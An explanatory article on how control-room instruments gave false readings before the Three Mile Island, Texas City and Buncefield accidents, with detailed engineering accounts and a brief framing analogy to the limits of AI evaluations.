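# Trusted instruments that misreported plant state before industrial accidents, and what they imply for AI evaluations

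## How can a working instrument give a false picture of a plant?

Operators at refineries, power stations and fuel depots cannot see the liquid inside a steel tank or the water inside a running reactor. They work from a control room, where lamps, dials and screens show readings from instruments around the site, and they rely on those readings to decide when to open valves and start pumps.

In several major industrial accidents, instruments gave readings that looked healthy but were wrong. This happened at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, in March 1979; at BP's Texas City refinery, near Houston, in March 2005; and at Buncefield, an oil storage depot in Hertfordshire, England, in December 2005. Official inquiries later compared the instrument readings with the actual state of each plant. Developers judge AI systems partly by evaluations, which are tests that score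 a system's behaviour on chosen tasks to support a claim about its abilities or safety. A good score can mislead in a similar way, because it can come from something other than the property that matters.

### From the plant to the control room

Operators learn a plant's actual physical state, such as whether a valve is open or a tank is full, through a chain of devices. A sensor responds to a physical quantity, a transmitter sends a signal to the control room, electronics process the signal, and a display shows the result. An alarm sounds if the result crosses a set limit, and an operator has to interpret the readings and alarms. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's December 2025 report *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* follows this path through modern digital plants and describes how its parts degrade.

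Sensors rarely measure directly what an operator wants to know. They measure a proxy, a quantity that usually moves with the one that matters. A cook who judges a roast by its time in the oven is using a proxy, which can mislead if the roast is twice the usual size. Many level instruments infer the height of a liquid from the pressure it exerts or from the position of a float. Managers use proxies too. At Texas City the rate of personal injuries was very low, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) concluded that this had misled BP about process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases. Sensors can also fail by drifting away from the right value, sticking at one value or going dead.

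The next link is the level transmitter, which sends a continuous reading of liquid level to the control room, but only over its span, the range of values it can measure. It cannot distinguish between levels beyond that range. The transmitter at Texas City covered only five feet near the bottom of a 170-foot tower. The cable or network that carries the signal is also a weak point. Kisner and colleagues (2009), cited by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found that a degraded communication link can deprive the operator of the same information as a failed sensor.

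Once the signal arrives, software may calculate further values from it, and here a single fault can spread. Take a tank with one pipe in and one pipe out, and suppose that the plant has sensors for the level and the outflow but none for the inflow. The software can work out the inflow from the other two:

inflow = outflow + (area of the tank × rise in level per hour)

Suppose the tank's area is 100 square metres, and 50 cubic metres an hour flow in and 50 flow out, so the true level stays constant. The level sensor then starts to drift upwards by a tenth of a metre an hour. The software computes an inflow of 50 + (100 × 0.1), or 60 cubic metres an hour. The operator sees a rising level and an inflow larger than the outflow, as if the tank were filling. The two readings agree because both depend on the same sensor. A separate flow meter on the inlet would have read 50, contradicting the rising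 level.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes this point with experiments by Reising and Sanderson, which tested how well people could tell a faulty sensor from a faulty process. Four groups of eleven students ran a simulated pasteurising plant, with either a full or a minimal set of sensors and either a conventional diagram or a more graphical display. Three of the groups diagnosed fewer than half of the faults correctly. Only the group with both the full set of sensors and the graphical display did better, while the group with the graphical display and the minimal set did worst. Because these were students running a simplified plant, the percentages are weak evidence of how trained operators would perform, but anyone would face the same ambiguity because it comes from the arithmetic.

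A display can also have the right number without showing it where the operator will see it. At Buncefield, the gauging system had one screen, on which supervisors could fully view only one tank at a time. On the night of the accident, the window for the tank that overflowed was at or near the back of a stack, according to *Buncefield*, the report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major accident hazards. At Three Mile Island, some of the important indicators were on the back of the control panel.

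Alarms are meant to spare people from watching every number. Most of them compare a reading with a limit, so if the reading is wrong, the alarm can be wrong too. Plants therefore often add a high-level switch, a separate device that trips when liquid reaches a set height and sounds an alarm or stops the filling. Too many alarms are also a problem. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, more than 100 went off early in that accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged them fell more than an hour behind.

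The operator, at the end of the chain, combines readings, training and experience into a picture of what the plant is doing. In experiments at the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme, two crews worked through simulated accidents in which some indications were missing or false. They noticed the bad indications in most of the scenarios, typically because someone pointed out a suspect reading to the whole crew and they checked it against others. The crews missed bad indications when they were focused on other parts of the accident or the details of a procedure. Two crews are too few for statistics, and the researchers treated the results as qualitative.

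### Orders and their results

Signals also travel from the control room to the plant. An operator or an automatic controller sends a signal to close a valve, and a motor or a magnet is supposed to close it. The commanded state is the condition that a control signal has ordered, whether or not the equipment has reached it. Someone who presses a garage door button in the kitchen and sees its lamp go out knows that the signal was sent, but a bicycle may have stopped the door from closing.

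When a plant is working normally, a valve's commanded state is an excellent proxy for its actual state, because valves nearly always move as commanded. The commanded state is also cheap to display, because the signal already exists and the valve needs no sensor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that a control-room display can take its feed from any component in the chain. Two adjacent lamps may therefore show different things, one the reading from a sensor on the equipment and the other the command sent to it, and an operator cannot tell which is which by looking.

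A screen can show a control that does nothing. The Buncefield screen had a red emergency button that was supposed to close the valves on all the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it, and some of the supervisors did not know that.

### Four kinds of false reading

False readings like those that preceded these accidents fall into four kinds, depending on what made the reading differ from the plant's actual state.

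Sometimes an instrument measures something other than what it is labeled as measuring. Three Mile Island had a pilot-operated relief valve (PORV) that opened to release excess pressure from the reactor coolant. Its indicator light showed only whether the signal to close the valve had been sent. The light worked as designed, so a technician who tested the lamp and its wiring would have found nothing to repair. The error was that people took the light to mean the valve had closed.

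In other cases, the plant's condition moves outside the instrument's span, the range it can measure. Several instruments at Three Mile Island visibly went off-scale, which deprived the operators of information but did not give them a false value. It is more dangerous when an instrument keeps showing a believable value within its span. At 1:04 p.m. on the day of the Texas City explosion, the liquid in the tower stood at 158 feet, while the transmitter reading corresponded to 7.9 feet. The control board operator had thought the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the span. But such a reading is evidence about the tower only if the liquid level is also within the span, and the operator could not tell that from the transmitter. Operators had reported the transmitter as inaccurate before the startup, but no calibration could have made an instrument with a five-foot span report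 a level of 158 feet.

A frozen instrument measures the right thing, within its range, until its reading stops changing with what it measures. A frozen video baby monitor keeps showing a sleeping child even if the child has woken. The tank gauge at Buncefield stuck at 03:05 while petrol continued to flow in, and the tank's three level alarms did not sound because they all depended on the stuck reading.

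The last kind is an instrument that somebody has left disabled, often after maintenance or a test. It may have no defective parts. The high-level switch at Buncefield had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but the people who fitted and tested the switch did not know what the padlock was for.

These kinds of problem can occur together, as at Buncefield, where a frozen gauge and a disabled switch served the same tank. But they need different remedies. Recalibrating the Three Mile Island light would not have helped, whereas a close look at the lever on the Buncefield switch would have been enough for someone who knew its correct position to see that the switch was disabled.

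### Why a dead device looks healthy on a quiet day

Engineers use the term "silent failure" for a fault that produces no alarm or visible sign until the device is needed. For example, a torch kept for power cuts can have flat batteries for a year without anyone noticing, because it looks the same as a working one until someone tries to switch it on.

High-level switches are especially prone to failing unnoticed. A working switch trips only when the liquid reaches a set height, and a disabled one never trips, so the two behave identically while the level stays below that height. In a well-run plant, that is nearly every day, and months without a trip are therefore no sign that the switch works. The better operators are at keeping the level down, the less they learn about whether the switch would trip if the level rose too high.

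A frozen gauge is easier to catch, at least in principle. A stuck gauge and a working one both show a flat line when nothing is entering or leaving the tank, but tanks routinely fill and empty, and only the stuck gauge stays flat when they do. Supervisors at Buncefield had caught their gauge sticking on earlier occasions. Spotting the fault requires comparing the reading with a second source of information about what is flowing in or out. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, later versions of the same gauging system could make this comparison automatically and alert staff to an unexpectedly static reading.

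An alarm can fail when it is needed without anyone noticing. In the early hours of 23 March 2005, the liquid in the Texas City tower rose past the heights at which two separate alarms should have sounded. One sounded, but the other, the high-level switch, did not. To notice the failure, someone had to be expecting both alarms. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that nobody noticed, so nobody wrote a work order or made a note in the logbook.

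Designers can make some instrument failures visible. Under guidance that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies to control rooms, a failed sensor or instrument should produce a distinct change on the display, such as a needle dropping off its scale. This works well when an instrument loses its signal or power, but it helps much less with a gauge that keeps sending a plausible number, or with a switch that signals only when a tank is full. Until the tank fills, a failed switch of this kind looks the same as a working one.

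### The three accidents in brief

The table compares the main false readings with the actual state of each plant. It lists two instruments for Buncefield because the gauge and its back-up failed on the same night.

| Accident | Instrument | What it showed | What was true | Deaths and injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979 | Relief-valve indicator light | The signal to close had gone out; operators took the valve to be closed | The valve was stuck open, and coolant escaped for over two hours | No immediate deaths or injuries; severe damage to the reactor core |
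| Texas City, 23 March 2005 | Level transmitter on a distillation tower | About 7.9 feet of liquid, and falling (1:04 p.m.) | 158 feet of liquid | 15 killed, 180 injured |
| Buncefield, 11 December 2005 | Tank gauge and independent high-level switch | A constant level from 03:05; no alarm from the switch | The tank was still filling, and it overflowed by 05:37 | No deaths, over 40 injured |

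## Why did the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island suggest a closed valve?

The reactor that failed at Three Mile Island, TMI-2, was the second of two on the site. Metropolitan Edison (Met Ed), the local electricity company, ran it, and the engineering company Babcock & Wilcox had supplied it. Water carried heat from the uranium fuel in the reactor core to two steam generators. There the heat boiled a separate supply of water, and the steam drove a turbine. To keep the reactor water liquid at close to 600°F, far above its ordinary boiling point of 212°F, the plant held it at about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi), nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

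### The valve on top of the pressurizer

A tall tank called the pressurizer kept that pressure steady. A pipe connected the bottom of the tank to the reactor's cooling circuit. Water filled the lower part of the tank and steam filled the top. Steam compresses much more easily than water, so it acted as a cushion. If the coolant warmed and expanded, water rose in the pressurizer and compressed the steam, and the pressure climbed gradually. In normal operation, this was the only steam in the reactor coolant system.

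The PORV sat on top of the pressurizer. It was "pilot-operated", meaning a small valve controlled a large one. When the pressure in the pressurizer reached 2,255 psi, a circuit sent power to a solenoid, a coil that becomes a magnet when current flows through it. The solenoid opened the pilot valve, which let steam out of a chamber behind the main valve's disc. With less pressure behind the disc, the steam in the pressurizer pushed it off its seat and escaped through a drain pipe to a tank on the floor of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. When the pressure in the pressurizer dropped to 2,205 psi, the circuit cut the power. The pilot valve was then supposed to close, letting pressure build up again behind the disc and return it to its seat.

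The designers had allowed for a PORV that failed to close. A second valve, the block valve, sat on the pipe between the pressurizer and the PORV, and the operators could shut it from the control room. Shutting it would completely stop a leak through the PORV, but somebody first had to suspect one.

### What the light showed

The indicator light in the control room was lit while the solenoid had power and dark when it did not. The light was not connected to a sensor on the pilot valve or the main disc, so it tracked only the first of several steps in operating the valve. If the pilot valve jammed or the disc failed to return to its seat, the light still went out when the power was cut.

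The relief valve (PORV) needed power to open and was meant to close without it. Cutting the power was therefore the order to close, and the lamp went dark when this happened. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island wrote that "the signal had been sent to close the PORV". That signal was the power cut, although the wording could suggest a separate message that turned the lamp on.

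The lamp was lit while the circuit was signaling the valve to open and went dark when that signal stopped. The operators took the dark lamp to mean that the valve was closed, but the lamp would also have been dark if the valve had stuck open after losing power.

The plant added the indicator light as a safety improvement after the PORV at the same unit stuck open about a year before the accident. The light showed operators when the circuit was signaling the valve to open, including when it did so wrongly. In the 1979 accident, the valve stayed open after its power went off, which the light could not show.

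In that situation the light was arguably worse than no light at all, because it gave operators a misleading answer at a glance. Without it, they would have had to work out whether the valve had closed from the temperature of the drain pipe and the condition of the drain tank, both of which depended on whether steam was actually coming through.

The plant's quality checks were unlikely to catch the mistake. Met Ed applied its quality assurance programme only to equipment it classed as "safety-related", which was all the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required. The PORV was not in that class, although a PORV stuck open lets coolant escape from the reactor's cooling system. After the accident, the NRC's *Task II.D* called for design changes wherever a plant needed them to give positive indication of valve position.

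### From the turbine trip to the block valve

The accident began in another part of the plant, where workers had been trying to clear a blockage in equipment that purified the water going to the steam generators. The valves there shut, probably because water had leaked into the air lines that controlled them. The pumps feeding the steam generators then stopped, and without water the steam generators could no longer carry heat away from the reactor.

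Investigators could reconstruct what followed in detail partly by luck. According to the President's Commission, Babcock & Wilcox had installed a special data recorder for the plant's start-up and never removed it, and it supplied much of the useful record. Times in the table that are given to the second are measured from the first pump trip.

| Time (a.m.) | In the plant | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
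| 4:00:36 | The feedwater pumps tripped; the turbine shut down two seconds later | The first alarms sounded |
| By 4:00:44 | Pressure reached 2,255 psi and the PORV opened; control rods dropped into the core and stopped the nuclear reaction | The operators began their routine response to a shutdown |
| 4:00:49 | Pressure was down to 2,205 psi; the PORV should have closed but stuck open | The PORV light was out |
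| About 4:03 | Emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute | Pressurizer level was rising and pressure falling |
| About 4:05 | Injection dropped to less than 100 gallons a minute | An operator shut down one pump and throttled the other |
| About 4:06 | Water in the reactor coolant system began to boil | Pressurizer level rose further |
| 4:11 | Water was collecting in the sump at the bottom of the containment building | A high-water alarm sounded |
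| 4:15 | A safety disc on the drain tank burst | The operators did not connect this with the PORV |
| 5:14 and 5:41 | The main coolant pumps were shaking as steam passed through them | The operators shut down two pumps, then the other two |
| By 6:15 | The water had dropped below the top of the core | Radiation alarms had been sounding in the containment building |
| 6:22 | The leak through the PORV stopped | The operators closed the block valve |

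After the nuclear reaction stopped, radioactive material left in the fuel kept decaying and at first gave off about 6 percent of the heat that the reactor had been making. Removing that heat takes a steady supply of water, but for 2 hours and 22 minutes water and steam escaped through the relief valve, which everyone thought was closed.

A second problem distracted the operators in the opening minutes. Three emergency pumps had started to supply the steam generators, and operator Craig Faust could see that they were running, but a closed valve on each of the two lines kept the water from getting through. Two lights on the panel correctly showed that these valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. After eight minutes Faust checked the valve lights one by one, found the closed pair and opened them. The delay did little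 to change the outcome, but it took up the operators' attention when they most needed to focus on the PORV. They had missed two accurate lights while relying on the PORV light, which was in plain view and misled them all.

### The water level rose while the reactor lost water

The false belief about the valve would not have destroyed the core on its own. The emergency injection pumps had started automatically, and the President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the PORV stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps running at full flow. The operators cut the flow because of another instrument, which measured the water level in the pressurizer.

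No instrument directly measured how much water was in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from the water level in the pressurizer. This works only while the rest of the system is full of liquid, with no steam, because any water added must then rise into the pressurizer and any water lost must drain from it.

At TMI-2 that condition stopped holding about five and a half minutes into the accident. Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure on it falls, and the open PORV had let the pressure drop so far that the hot coolant boiled, forming steam bubbles in the reactor and its pipes. Steam at that pressure takes up more than ten times as much room as the water it came from, so the bubbles pushed liquid out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer. The level there could therefore rise even without added water.

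The bookkeeping for the pressurizer looks roughly like this, with every quantity a volume:

rise in pressurizer water = water pumped in − water lost + expansion through heating + steam formed elsewhere

Suppose the pumps add 5 cubic metres of water, 15 cubic metres escape, the temperature stays the same and new steam fills 12 cubic metres of the reactor and pipes. Ignoring the small volume of water that turned into steam, the pressurizer gains 5 − 15 + 0 + 12 = 2 cubic metres. Its level rises even though the system as a whole has lost a net 10 cubic metres of water. The level instrument correctly measures the height of water in the pressurizer, but it is a mistake to infer from that height how much water the rest of the system holds.

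The level began to rise at 48 seconds because the operators had turned on a pump and more water was going in than was leaving through the PORV. It rose further when the steam generators boiled dry and the coolant heated up and expanded. Steam bubbles became the main cause only after that. The instrument would have shown one continuous rise, with no sign of when the level stopped indicating how much water the reactor held.

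The operators had been trained to avoid a high water level in the pressurizer. If water filled the tank, the steam cushion would vanish and the plant would "go solid". Pressure would then be hard to control, because even a small change in the water's volume would cause a large change in pressure, which could damage the system. Edward Frederick, the other operator at the panel, later testified that the rising level had made him think "we were soon going to have a solid system". About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps came on, he shut one down and throttled the other. The crew also began to drain coolant through the let-down line, a pipe for removing surplus water.

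In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons escaped through the PORV and the let-down line, more than a third of the system's capacity. The loss averaged 320 gallons a minute, and for long stretches the emergency pumps replaced only a fraction of it or were not running.

The leak itself kept the water level reading high, which seemed to support the light's indication that there was no leak. The stuck valve had lowered the pressure, which caused water to boil, and the boiling held the level up. A high reading therefore does not rule out a leak at the top of the pressurizer, because such a leak can cause it.

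### The signs of a leak, and why the crew discounted them

Other instruments pointed to an open valve from early on. The clearest sign was that the coolant pressure kept falling after the emergency pumps had started, while the temperature levelled off. A crew that knew this pattern would have recognised a loss of coolant. TMI-2's operators could also have compared the pressure and temperature with a table of water's boiling point at different pressures, which would have shown that the reactor's water was boiling. They knew in general terms what this condition was, but had no specific training in its dangers to the core.

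The crew knew that level and pressure normally rose and fell together. George Kunder, the unit's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 a.m. and found the level at the top of its range and the pressure low. He testified that he had never seen this before. The crew had not seen it either, in the plant or in simulator training. When the two readings disagreed, they acted on the level, which their training had taught them to control.

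A temperature sensor on the drain pipe below the PORV gave the most specific evidence about the valve itself. One emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign of an open PORV, and another required operators to close the block valve at 130°F. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered readings of about 230°F that morning, and the recorded data reached 285°F. Zewe dismissed the readings because the PORV or a neighbouring valve had been leaking slightly for some time, which kept the pipe warm, and he could recall earlier readings of just over 200°F. He also knew that the PORV had opened at the start of the accident, and he expected the pipe to stay hot for a while after steam had gone through it.

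The first of these reasons came from a fault that Met Ed had chosen to tolerate. The pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks, and nobody had closed the block valve, although the procedure required it. A reading above 130°F therefore no longer indicated a new problem. The difference between 200°F and 285°F could still have helped the crew, but Met Ed had not given them adequate information about the temperatures to expect after the PORV opened. Zewe's second reason was sensible at five past four but much weaker by five o'clock, because the pipe should have been cooling if it no longer carried steam.

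The escaping steam and water went first to the drain tank, whose instruments were on the back of the control panel, out of the operators' sight. The tank overflowed into the containment building's sump, where an alarm went off at 4:11, ten minutes into the accident. At about 4:20 a worker in the auxiliary building telephoned Frederick to report more than six feet of water in the sump. Frederick confirmed the figure on the control room computer and recommended switching off the sump pumps, because he did not know where the water had come from and did not want to send possibly radioactive water to another building. That was a careful decision, but it did not explain why the water was there. When the temperature and pressure rose inside the containment building, the crew turned on its fans and cooling equipment, again responding to a symptom without identifying the cause.

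Instruments around the core gave a less obvious clue at 4:20, when they measured more neutrons than normal because steam was displacing water in the core. The operators did not recognise what this meant. Shortly after 5:00, the four main coolant pumps began to vibrate severely because they were pumping steam along with the water. To protect the pumps and pipes, the crew followed their training and shut the pumps down in pairs, which ended the forced flow of coolant through the core.

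The most direct evidence of damage came later in the morning from thermocouples, small electrical thermometers that measured the temperature at the top of the core. The plant computer printed question marks in place of any reading above 700°F. When technicians measured the thermocouples' voltages by hand, some corresponded to more than 2,000°F and others to only a few hundred. The engineers in charge took this wide scatter as a sign that the thermocouples were faulty. According to calculations made after the accident, parts of the core had reached 3,500 to 4,000°F or more.

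Almost all of these signs had another possible explanation, and the crew dealt with them one at a time. They attributed the hot pipe to a leaky valve, the full sump to water from an unknown source, and the shaking to a problem with the pumps. A single open valve would have explained all three, as well as the low pressure. The crew did not look for a common cause because the light had already led them to rule out an open valve.

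The operators could also have easily checked for a leak through the PORV by closing the block valve. That would have stopped any leak within moments, and the pressure would have changed in response. The President's Commission noted that TMI-2's emergency procedure for a stuck-open PORV did not state that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve.

It is still uncertain who thought of closing the block valve. At about 6:00 a.m. Kunder joined a telephone conference with managers and Leland Rogers, the Babcock & Wilcox representative at the site. Rogers later testified that he had asked whether the block valve was shut. Kunder did not know, so he sent someone to check and learned that it was. Frederick once credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but he also testified that he and his colleagues had closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to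 try. The two people most often credited, Rogers and the incoming supervisor, had not spent the previous two hours looking at the panel.

The pressure began to rise when the block valve closed at 6:22, but the crew did not restart high-pressure injection for almost an hour, and then ran it for only 18 minutes. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been out of the water. The President's Commission estimated that the metal casing had failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods.

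### The warning from Davis-Besse

The same sequence had already occurred in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear power station that also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A PORV stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency injection, apparently because they trusted the level. The reactor was not seriously damaged because, unlike Three Mile Island, it was running at only 9 percent of full power, so its fuel had much less heat to shed, and the operators closed the block valve sooner, after about 20 minutes.

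Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated the incident, and people at both understood what could have happened. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. About a month later a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in an internal memorandum that if the incident had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered, with possible damage to the fuel. He urged the company in the strongest terms, as the President's Commission put it, to send operators clear instructions. No new instructions had gone out when TMI-2, running at 97 percent power, lost its feedwater 13 months later.

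A third warning came from an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity producer. He had analysed how operators might respond to a rising pressurizer level and falling pressure. Babcock & Wilcox received his report in April 1978, took nine months to reply, and never told the utilities that ran its reactors about his concern. The NRC and its advisory committee on reactor safety also received his analysis but did not alert the utilities.

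Before the accident at Three Mile Island, PORVs had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, including at Davis-Besse. The company had neither told its customers about these failures nor highlighted them in its operator training. An operator who knew about them would have had good reason to doubt that a dark lamp meant the valve was closed.

Part of the reason for the neglect was that the NRC's licensing reviews dealt mostly with the sudden break of a very large pipe, which would need a response so fast that only automatic equipment could provide it. A PORV stuck open is a small leak, which develops slowly enough for the outcome to depend on what the operators believe and do. The 1974 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) should have changed the regulators' priorities, because it had found that small leaks were much more likely than large breaks and could have the same consequences. By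 1979 American nuclear plants had accumulated more than 400 reactor-years of operation, and the President's Commission concluded from the study's figures that an accident like the one at Three Mile Island "should have been expected during that period".

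## Why did the level transmitter at Texas City show a falling level in a filling tower?

On the morning of 23 March 2005, a crew at BP's Texas City refinery pumped liquid into a distillation tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower had a level transmitter in direct contact with the liquid, unlike the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island, which had no sensor on its valve. Yet the transmitter's reading fell all morning while the tower filled almost to the top.

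### A tower with instruments only at the bottom

The tower, called the raffinate splitter, separated raffinate, a mixture of light hydrocarbons. It was 170 feet high and 12.5 feet across, with 70 trays inside. Pumps fed raffinate in near the middle. Liquid from the bottom circulated through a furnace, and the vapour it gave off rose through the trays. The lighter hydrocarbons left the top as vapour, and the heavier ones left the bottom as liquid, through a level control valve to storage tanks.

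When such a tower is running normally, the only deep pool of liquid is at its base, so that is where the designers put the transmitter. Its span ran from about four feet above the bottom to nine feet, and the control room saw the result as a percentage:

height in feet = 4 + 5 × (reading ÷ 100)

The startup procedure called for a reading of 50 percent, or 6.5 feet. No instrument measured the level above nine feet.

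The night crew began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. and stopped the pumps when the transmitter read 99 percent, which should have meant 8.95 feet. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later calculated from flow records that the liquid was at 13.3 feet, already above the range the transmitter could measure. The crew left the outlet valve closed. When the day crew restarted the feed at 9:51 a.m., the control board operator kept the outlet closed because he believed he had been told not to send heavy raffinate to storage. The operators in the unit had understood the same conversation to be about light raffinate.

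| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

In 108 minutes the indicated level fell by nine inches while the actual level rose by 91 feet. Investigators calculated the figures in the last column from recorded flows and temperatures, since nothing on the tower could have measured them at the time.

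### Why the reading fell

The transmitter used a displacer, a long solid body that hung in the liquid from a torque tube, a metal tube that twists under load. As the level rose along the displacer, the liquid supported more of its weight and the tube twisted less. The instrument converted the twist into a level reading.

The upward push is equal to the weight of the liquid that the body displaces:

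buoyant force = ρ × g × A × h

Here ρ is the density of the liquid, g is the acceleration due to gravity, A is the cross-section of the body and h is the length of it under the surface. The force depends on density as well as depth, so the instrument can infer a depth only if somebody has told it what density to assume. Engineers usually give this as specific gravity, the density of a liquid compared with that of water. If S is the true specific gravity, S₀ is the one assumed in the calibration and L is the full length of the body, then

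reading = 100% × (S ÷ S₀) × (h ÷ L)

Once liquid covers the whole body, h equals L and cannot increase, so the formula reduces to 100% × (S ÷ S₀), which does not depend on the liquid's level. Adding another hundred feet of raffinate does not change the reading, but heating the liquid lowers it, because hot liquid is less dense.

Investigators tested the transmitter at an independent workshop in three fluids of different density. They concluded that it would read 100 percent when fully covered by a liquid of specific gravity 0.705. Raffinate has a specific gravity of about 0.67 at ordinary outdoor temperatures, but only about 0.55 at 300°F, the temperature at the base of the tower when it overflowed. Because the reading of a fully covered transmitter is proportional to the liquid's specific gravity, it would read 100% × (0.55 ÷ 0.705), or 78 percent, at that temperature. This matches the reading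 in the control room at 1:04 p.m.

By the same formula, the table's other readings of 93, 88 and 80 percent correspond to specific gravities of about 0.66, 0.62 and 0.56, as expected of a liquid that was steadily getting hotter. The transmitter was in effect responding to temperature all morning, and it was in the hottest part of the tower because the furnace returned its liquid below the lowest tray, while colder liquid lay above.

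The transmitter's calibration setting was 0.8, but putting that number into the formula gives 69 percent at 1:04 p.m. instead of the 78 percent shown in the control room. The workshop result is the better guide because it reflects how the whole instrument behaved and matches the control room reading. With either figure, the calibration assumed a liquid much denser than hot raffinate.

The figure was wrong because nobody had updated the transmitter's data sheet since 1975, when the tower was used for a different process with a different feed. The sheet was kept in an engineer's office, and the technicians who calibrated the instruments did not normally receive it.

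An error like this could go uncorrected for years because it did little harm while the liquid level was within the transmitter's span. With hot raffinate halfway up the displacer, the transmitter would have read about 39 percent instead of 50, an error of roughly half a foot. Above the span, the same error was far more dangerous because the reading drifted down through believable values. A transmitter calibrated for hot raffinate would have stayed at the top of its scale, which would at least have looked odd.

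### What the flow rates showed

There was another way to estimate the level, and it needed no level instrument. Whatever goes into a tower and does not come out must still be inside it. Engineers call this sum a mass balance or material balance. The following calculation uses the feed rate recorded at 10:10 a.m., which was 20,000 barrels a day, and treats the tower as a plain cylinder:

- feed per hour = 20,000 × 42 gallons ÷ 24 = 35,000 gallons, or about 4,680 cubic feet
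- area of the tower = π × (12.5 ÷ 2)² = about 123 square feet
- rise in level = 4,680 ÷ 123 = about 38 feet an hour

The feed restarted at 9:51 with 13.3 feet of liquid in the tower. By 11:16 it had added about 54 feet, bringing the level to 67 feet, which matches the investigators' figure.

After that, the simple calculation underestimates the level. It gives 89 feet at 11:50, when the level was 98, and 122 feet at 12:42, when the level was 140. Most of the gap comes from the liquid expanding as it heated, which the calculation ignores. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board ran a fuller version for 1:13 p.m. and got 143 feet for cold liquid and 161 feet after accounting for heating.

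Liquid rising at 38 feet an hour would cross the transmitter's entire span in eight minutes. Instead, the reading fell slowly for three hours, while the operator knew the outlet valve was shut. The reading could have been correct only if the feed was going somewhere other than the tower.

The board operator had a reason to expect some drop in the level. In earlier startups it had fallen when the circulation pumps came on, because liquid left the tower to fill the pipes and heat exchangers. This time the night crew had already filled that equipment, but their logbook entry said only that they had "brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with", and he took this to mean that they had filled only the tower.

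A flow meter on the outlet was also misleading. At 9:40 a.m. the operator had opened the outlet valve for three minutes and then closed it. The displayed outflow should have dropped to zero, but it fell only to 4,300 barrels a day and was still 4,100 half an hour later. Investigators concluded that little or nothing was leaving the tower. Even if the meter had been right, the tower would still have been filling at about 30 feet an hour, with 20,000 barrels a day going in and 4,100 coming out.

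Nobody calculated the difference between the flow into the tower and the flow out. The control system showed the two flows on separate screens and did not calculate the difference itself. The startup procedure did not require a mass balance or explain how to do one.

### The last forty minutes

The crew first acted when the pressure rose. By 12:41 p.m., the rising liquid had compressed the nitrogen left in the top of the tower to 33 pounds per square inch. The crew thought the bottom of the tower was overheating, as it had in earlier startups, so they opened a vent and turned down the furnace. The control board operator also began to worry that no heavy raffinate was coming out. At 12:42 he opened the outlet valve to 15 percent and then opened it further in steps, but nothing flowed out until 12:59.

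From 1:02 p.m. the outflow at least matched the feed, and it soon exceeded it. The liquid level kept rising even as the tower lost material, because the contents were heating up. The very hot liquid leaving the bottom passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, and the average temperature in the tower rose by nearly 27°F in 14 minutes. The liquid expanded, and vapour bubbles that had earlier collapsed on meeting colder liquid now lasted. Less than a thousandth of the liquid had to boil to push the rest over the top. Opening the outlet was the right thing to do, but it came three hours late, and at first it sped up the heating.

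Heat therefore expanded the liquid, which raised its surface, but it also made the liquid around the displacer less dense, which lowered the reading.

At about 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled into the vapour pipe at the top of the tower. The pipe ran 148 feet down the side to three relief valves, and the weight of the liquid in it forced them open. Over the next six minutes the valves released about 51,900 gallons into the blowdown drum, a vessel with a stack open to the air. The drum's own high-level alarm also did not sound, probably because of a damaged float that the technicians' usual test could not detect. Liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated as it fell, and the vapour exploded at 1:20 p.m.

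### The alarms and the sight glass

The tower's other level indications were all in the bottom nine feet or so. One was an alarm that sounded when the transmitter read 72 percent, or 7.6 feet. It went off at 3:09 a.m., while the night crew was filling the tower, and stayed in the alarm state until the explosion. When the day operator arrived, he saw on his screen that someone had already acknowledged it. Because the alarm was already active before his shift began, it could not alert him to anything that happened during the shift.

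The other alarm was the high-level switch that had not gone off overnight. It was set at 7.9 feet, but worn and misaligned parts had jammed it. The operator took its silence as confirmation that the liquid had gone down. However, 7.9 feet corresponds to a transmitter reading of 78 percent, and the transmitter had been above that since the early hours, so if the transmitter was right, the switch should have been in alarm all morning. Anyone who knew the set height could have worked out that at least one of the two instruments was faulty, but the height did not appear in the procedure, the control system or the training materials, and the operators did not know it.

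Maintenance records from the two years before the accident contain several reports that the switch was faulty. A technician replaced a part, but this did not fix it. Further work was difficult because the valves that should have isolated the switch from the tower were leaking. Several work orders for the switch were still marked closed. One had no labour or materials charged to it, and maintenance workers told investigators that the repairs were never finished.

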